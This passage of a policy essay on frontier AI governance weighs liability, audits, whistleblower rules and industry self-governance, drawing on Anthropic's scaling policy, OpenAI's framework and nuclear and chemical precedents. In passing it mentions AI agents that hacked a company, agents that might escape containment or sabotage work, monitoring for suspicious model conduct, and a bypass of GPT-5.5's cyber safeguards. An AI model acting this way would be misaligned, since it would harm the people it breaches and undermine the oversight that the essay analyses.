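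A plaintiff who claims negligence generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. An institute's findings could help prove the second point, for example by showing that a developer saw warning signs and carried on. They are less useful for proving that a particular failure caused a particular injury. Criminal law is even harder to apply because it usually requires proof of intent, and perhaps nobody intended what the AI agent did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, therefore urged the Senate to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

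Liability would also give insurers a reason to read the institutes' reports. An insurer that might have to pay for the next breach would want to know how well a developer contains its agents, and could charge more to one that refused an audit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at an October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. The act makes nuclear operators carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but caps what they owe. A similar cap for AI would leave the public to bear the cost of the worst disasters, which METR worries about most. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices.

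Large buyers can act sooner than courts or insurers. A bank or a government department could refuse to sign a contract until a developer supplied a recent audit, without any new law. But buyers will mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A hospital has good reason to check whether a model leaks patients' records, but much less reason to pay for a study of whether the developer's internal agents might escape.

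### Employees who report wrongdoing

Staff often know about a problem long before an outside assessor does. SB 53 bars developers from preventing or punishing covered employees' reports of serious dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their lawyers' fees, Wilson Sonsini notes, so in this one respect they do not have to wait for the attorney general to act.

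The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not reports to evaluators like METR. An engineer who told METR about a skipped safety test would have to rely on the company's own rules or other laws for protection, even if METR was the outsider best able to understand the problem. This omission is serious given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their outside contacts. Lawmakers could correct it by also protecting employees' reports to a registered auditor or an IVO.

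Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic reached legislators faster. AP observed that legislators seemed to be responding partly to him when they questioned OpenAI later that week. A resignation can attract more attention than a technical report, but a person can usually do it only once, and it removes someone who is worried from the company.

### Experts nobody elected

METR, AVERI and AI Now often speak of the public interest, but the public did not choose them. Their staff and donors decide which dangers they study. Someone who has lost a job to AI or lives beside a data centre may care about different questions and have no way to raise them with METR.

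The institutes have made only limited attempts to consult the public. METR's list of its updates since 2023 includes five responses to requests for comment from American government bodies and one open call for test tasks, but no request for ordinary people's views on what it should study. The Ada Lovelace Institute has gone much further. In 2020 it brought together 50 members of the British public to weigh the evidence on facial recognition and similar technologies and say what they would accept, and it published their recommendations. A similar exercise on the risk of losing control of AI would be harder, but citizens' juries have dealt with technical subjects before.

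The institutes can reply that they do not govern anyone. Senators were free to ignore Painter's testimony, and voters can remove senators. If experts needed a popular mandate before giving evidence, legislators would depend even more on the companies for their facts. Opinion polls also suggest that the public broadly shares the institutes' concern. Wiblin cites figures showing that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Such a poll supports having rules, but METR can't use it to decide whether to study sabotage by AI agents or the surveillance of workers.

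This reply works for institutes that only publish. It is weaker once government gives private assessors an official role, as SB 813 does. The June version of the bill would have created a commission with one seat for civil society and another for workers. The final law gives the job to a state agency instead. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". People affected by AI systems should have at least as secure a role in writing the criteria as the engineers who build those systems.

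Openness would also help. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that in 2023 the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. Neither the press nor the public could check the claims made there. By contrast, METR's evidence at Hawley's hearing was on the record, where anyone could dispute it.

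### Audits and corporate power

AI Now has a different objection to audits. It has argued since 2023 that they can draw attention away from direct limits on powerful companies. An auditor checks whether a system meets a standard, which takes for granted that the company should build and sell it. The largest companies are also best placed to supply the expertise and access that audits require, which can give them more influence over the standard. On this view, a government that spends years arranging audits may believe it has dealt with the industry while the companies grow too powerful to regulate.

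The Illinois law fits this description fairly well. Its auditors will check a company's conduct against promises the company wrote itself, and a clean report could become an argument against stricter rules. Some of AI Now's concerns also fall outside any safety audit. In June 2026, its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about the risk that the AI industry poses to the American economy, whether or not there is an AI bubble (AI Now Institute).

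But the technology industry lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, and helped get audits removed from New York's law. Companies would be unlikely to fight so hard against a harmless distraction. Limits on corporate power also need evidence and enforcement. If a law barred developers from running agents above a certain level of ability without strict containment, somebody would have to measure the ability and inspect the containment. Hawley, who wants to make developers pay for the harm they cause, based his first questions on METR's findings.

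AI Now is right that legislators have limited time and that passing an audit law can use up the political will for stronger measures. That risk is greatest when the audit has no consequences. If the law required a developer to correct serious failings before its next release, and let a regulator stop the release if it did not, the audit would limit what the company may do.

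## Industry self-governance compared with outside scrutiny

Auditors in Illinois will check developers against rules the developers wrote, which raises the question of how much such rules achieve without an auditor. Under self-governance, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. The governance of frontier AI still relies heavily on this approach.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

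Safety frameworks are the most detailed form of self-governance. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is an employee, propose changes to the rules. The board approves them after consulting the trust that controls the company. The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. About once a year, Anthropic hires an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

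Developers also work through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports, partly to help its members keep their promises, and lets them exchange information about threats. It does not publish inspections or grades of its members.

Governments have also asked companies for voluntary pledges. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the next year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the model weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not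 keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying the companies would be "policing each other", but the one-page accord gives no company the right to inspect another.

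| Form | Who wrote it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Whatever the company decides, unless a law applies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | No public checks | No public penalty |
| White House pledges, 2023 | The Biden administration and the companies | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
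| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Two governments and the companies | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | The Trump administration and the companies | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees | Bad publicity |

The accord now has a timetable. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But four weeks is little time to find a competent auditor in such a small field, so a company that has not already chosen one may well hire whoever is available.

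### The case for letting companies govern themselves

A developer learns about a new danger long before anyone else, and it has the people and records to investigate. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or models. An outside institute could inspect such a system but would find it very hard to build one. The company's rules also apply during training, when most outsiders have no access.

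Companies can change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas California has until 2028 to write the rules for licensing its private assessors. A legislature that wrote detailed tests into law in 2023 would have designed them for chatbots, before models could use computers and work for hours on their own.

Companies can also share confidential information more easily with their own employees than with outsiders. Anthropic promises to show the full text of each risk report to at least 200 employees, which is more people than METR employs. Those employees can object if the public version is misleading, provided they trust the company not to punish them.

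Some voluntary steps have been expensive. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic by listing steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying the model Mythos, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the listed steps cost Anthropic a good deal, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. A company that cared only about next quarter's revenue would probably not have taken all of them.

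Voluntary rules can also give legislators a tested model to copy. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to have one. The company also says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Three jurisdictions would probably not have adopted the same requirement so soon if no company had tried it first.

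### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The freedom to revise rules quickly also lets a company loosen them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that language.

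Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

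Anthropic also gave a scientific reason. It had expected to be able to show other companies and governments clearly when a model had crossed a threshold into danger. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A threshold that nobody can measure is a poor basis for triggering an expensive pause, whether the company or an outside body enforces it.

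Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have understood this. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

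Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved a tougher standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its model weights, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will rarely hold while several companies release models of similar ability within weeks of each other.

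Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular risk reports, which also cover some models that only its staff use, and a published roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal by 6 October, nearly three months early. The goal was to automate attacks on its own biological weapons filters and match or beat all the outside hackers it pays to attack them. This is worth more than a general promise to improve security because the target was measurable and could have been missed. But Anthropic chose the target and the comparison, and declared the result itself.

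Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last because a company that relies on an escape clause has a reason to pretend that it contributes little to the danger. They are probably right that retreating openly was better than hiding it, but either way, people who counted on the promise for protection no longer have it.

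### A threshold the company declares for itself

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats it as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

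Earlier drafts of the filing show how much depends on the company noticing a significant acceleration. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify one until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it through a filing that American law requires of companies selling shares, not through the voluntary policy that defines the threshold.

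METR had examined the same question with access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's public position was that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was to 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

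The consequences of meeting the threshold are mild. Under the policy, Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research, keep fuller records of its development work, test its models more systematically and submit its reports to outside review, but it does not have to stop anything. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, even a lower threshold for automated research required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That requirement is now a recommendation to the industry.

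This sequence supports both sides. Anthropic had argued that burdensome thresholds tempt a company not to declare them, and it declared this one after the burden had eased. Such candour is useful to governments and investors, but it is also what one would expect from a company when the rule no longer restrains it much.

### OpenAI's rules before and after the breach

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The revision also removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to other company policies.

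In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI moved to tighten its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began another rewrite of its framework as its model Astra approached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said staff could not proceed with training runs until the runs met the new requirements. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier safety assumptions had been too weak, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

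On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The label brought stricter safeguards, and nobody outside the company could have made OpenAI apply it.

A company does sometimes tighten its rules when they are about to constrain it. OpenAI did this after agents had broken into another business and while legislators were demanding its records, and nobody can say how much it would have changed its rules without that pressure. The people who apply the rules can change as well. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its senior members elsewhere. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI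 denied this and said that the research leaders for each danger all reported to its head of safety. Outsiders have no organisation chart to help them judge which description is fairer.

### Did companies keep their pledges?

The fullest study of a voluntary AI pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the commitments of 2023. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

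The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only two companies, neither of them OpenAI, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

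Like Stanford's transparency index, these scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company may score low on security because it keeps its measures secret, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, and Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

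The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The members are also large companies with many staff to write policies, and most of them had helped to shape the pledges as the first to sign, so their higher scores may not be due to the Forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The study has no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show that the pledges changed what anyone did.

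Wang and colleagues mainly fault the design of the promises, since the White House created no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. Their proposed remedies include more precise wording and a public report from each company six months after signing. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier promises by setting dates, but companies could satisfy it by hiring an auditor and keeping the findings private.

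Compliance with the main Seoul pledge is easier to count, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, a year after the deadline, that 12 companies, including Anthropic, had adopted frameworks. Even if all 12 had signed the pledge, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework. Compliance with the other Seoul promises is easier to dispute. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British politicians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

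### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries have much longer records of self-governance. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation collapsed, and in 1988 its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which was compulsory for members. Companies promised to follow codes on subjects including pollution, accident prevention and transport. They reported on their own progress, and for many years the association did not require outside inspections or expel any company for poor performance.

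Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a government register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by toxicity and adjusting for the size and type of plant. Members did not improve faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly. Members had also tended to be dirtier than other companies to begin with.

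King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions. The public saw one label for the whole programme, so a company could benefit from the better reputation while others paid to earn it. Careful members then had less reason to keep spending money themselves.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16%, but found in a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, that it reduced accidents by about two thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI developers will probably govern themselves fairly well where a failure would hurt them directly, as theft of their weights would, and less well where most of the harm would fall on others.

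The nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-governance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and all of them joined. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then grades the plant. The heads of the other companies learn the grade, and it affects the operator's insurance premiums.

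Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from the idea that an accident at any plant would threaten every operator. Each company therefore had good reason to worry about its worst-run competitor. But INPO's persuasion did not always work. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that its management was failing, and the company's two top executives soon left. It took the regulator's power to close the plant to make the owner act on INPO's detailed criticism.

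Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer at American plants in the following decades. This does not prove that INPO caused the improvement, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's inspectors and the government's had both missed it.

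INPO also worked largely in secret. Its plant reports are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold INPO reports that a consumer group had requested. Publication may have been unnecessary because the people who read the grades (rival executives, insurers and the regulator) could all put pressure on a bad operator. Secrecy may even have made staff more willing to admit mistakes. The case is evidence against the view that public disclosure is always the best way to reduce a risk.

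Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and an incident at one can affect the others. The breach of Hugging Face brought demands for regulation of the whole industry, not only of OpenAI. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without gaining a competitive advantage. Anthropic could hardly let a team from OpenAI, a direct competitor, read its training records. American nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the White House accord has no peer inspections and no regulator behind it. In these respects the accord looks much more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, although it includes external auditors and board committees, which Responsible Care lacked at first.

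### The two approaches side by side

The table compares self-governance with scrutiny by a public-interest institute that works by agreement with the company.

| Question | Self-governance | Outside institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The company, or several companies together | The institute, though it often judges a company by the company's own policy |
| Who sees the evidence? | Company staff | The institute, as far as the company allows; anyone, for tests of public models |
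| Who may publish? | The company | The institute, subject to agreed redactions and sometimes a veto |
| Who can stop a release? | The company's executives or board | Nobody at the institute |
| Who pays? | The company | Donors, governments or the company |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The company in part; the public for the largest harms | The institute in reputation; the public for the largest harms |

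Companies that govern themselves have better access to evidence and more power to stop a release. Public-interest institutes are better at publishing what they find and usually have less to gain from a particular answer. Neither has both the motive and the means to hold back a dangerous model against its developer's commercial interest, which is why so many people on both sides of the argument call for legislation.

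Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a general way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said that it fixed the fault and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version and that OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may have been sound, and the institute's test was useful because it led to the repair, but the company alone decided that the repair was good enough.

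The most serious weakness of self-governance is that a company's shareholders do not bear all the losses its errors could cause. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have no financial reason to care how far the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the company's value, but they would receive much of the profit from taking the risk. Before the sale, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led that statement, so its newsletter is not a neutral source on the dispute, but the argument about shareholders does not depend on it.

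Outside institutes have a different bias. If METR helped to delay a harmless model for six months, patients and businesses would go without its benefits during that time, and hardly anyone would blame METR. An institute could therefore be too cautious for reasons unrelated to money. Developers are right to want a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and Brundage and colleagues would give them one as long as the developers cannot influence the conclusions.

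### Where each needs the other

An institute relies on a developer's own controls as well as on the access the developer grants. If the company keeps no record of what its agents did, an embedded evaluator has nothing to read. Better self-governance therefore makes outside scrutiny easier and more informative. Under the White House accord, for example, external auditors are supposed to assess internal controls that the companies must first build.

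Companies need outside reviewers because their own reassurances convince few people. Anthropic writes in its policy that it wants the public and its own employees to take reviewers' judgements seriously. It therefore excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company, and individuals with a stake or close personal ties. A favourable finding from METR is useful to Anthropic only if readers believe that METR could have published an unfavourable one, so a developer that weakens its evaluators too much loses the credibility it wanted from them.

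Outside assessors might also help with the competition that led Anthropic to abandon its promise to pause. The company has agreed to match some of its rivals' safety measures, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell what those rivals are doing. An assessor who had examined both Anthropic and a rival could provide that information.

Whether this would be enough depends on what the companies want. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to delay a risky model. Each values the outcome at 10 if both delay, 8 if it releases alone, 4 if both release and 0 if it delays alone. If a developer thinks its rival will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 10p on average and releasing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so delaying is better when p is above two thirds. Each developer would prefer that both delay but fears being the only one to do so, so an assessor who could credibly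 report that the rival had stopped might change the decision.

Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 12 to a company because the winner takes most of the market. If p is the probability that its rival delays, releasing is worth 12p + 4(1 − p), which is always more than the 10p from delaying. Both companies therefore release, although both would prefer that neither did, and better information cannot change this. Only a penalty would, and it would have to cost a company more than 2 even if the company were certain that its rival would delay.

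Amodei and Altman, who both backed a slowdown in September, describe something like the first case. If they mean it, verified information about each other's companies should be very valuable to them, and they could show that they value it by giving the same assessors equally deep access to both. So far, Anthropic has given METR much better terms than OpenAI has. The fear of rivals "blazing ahead" is consistent with either case, and a company in the second case would have strong reason to talk as if it were in the first.
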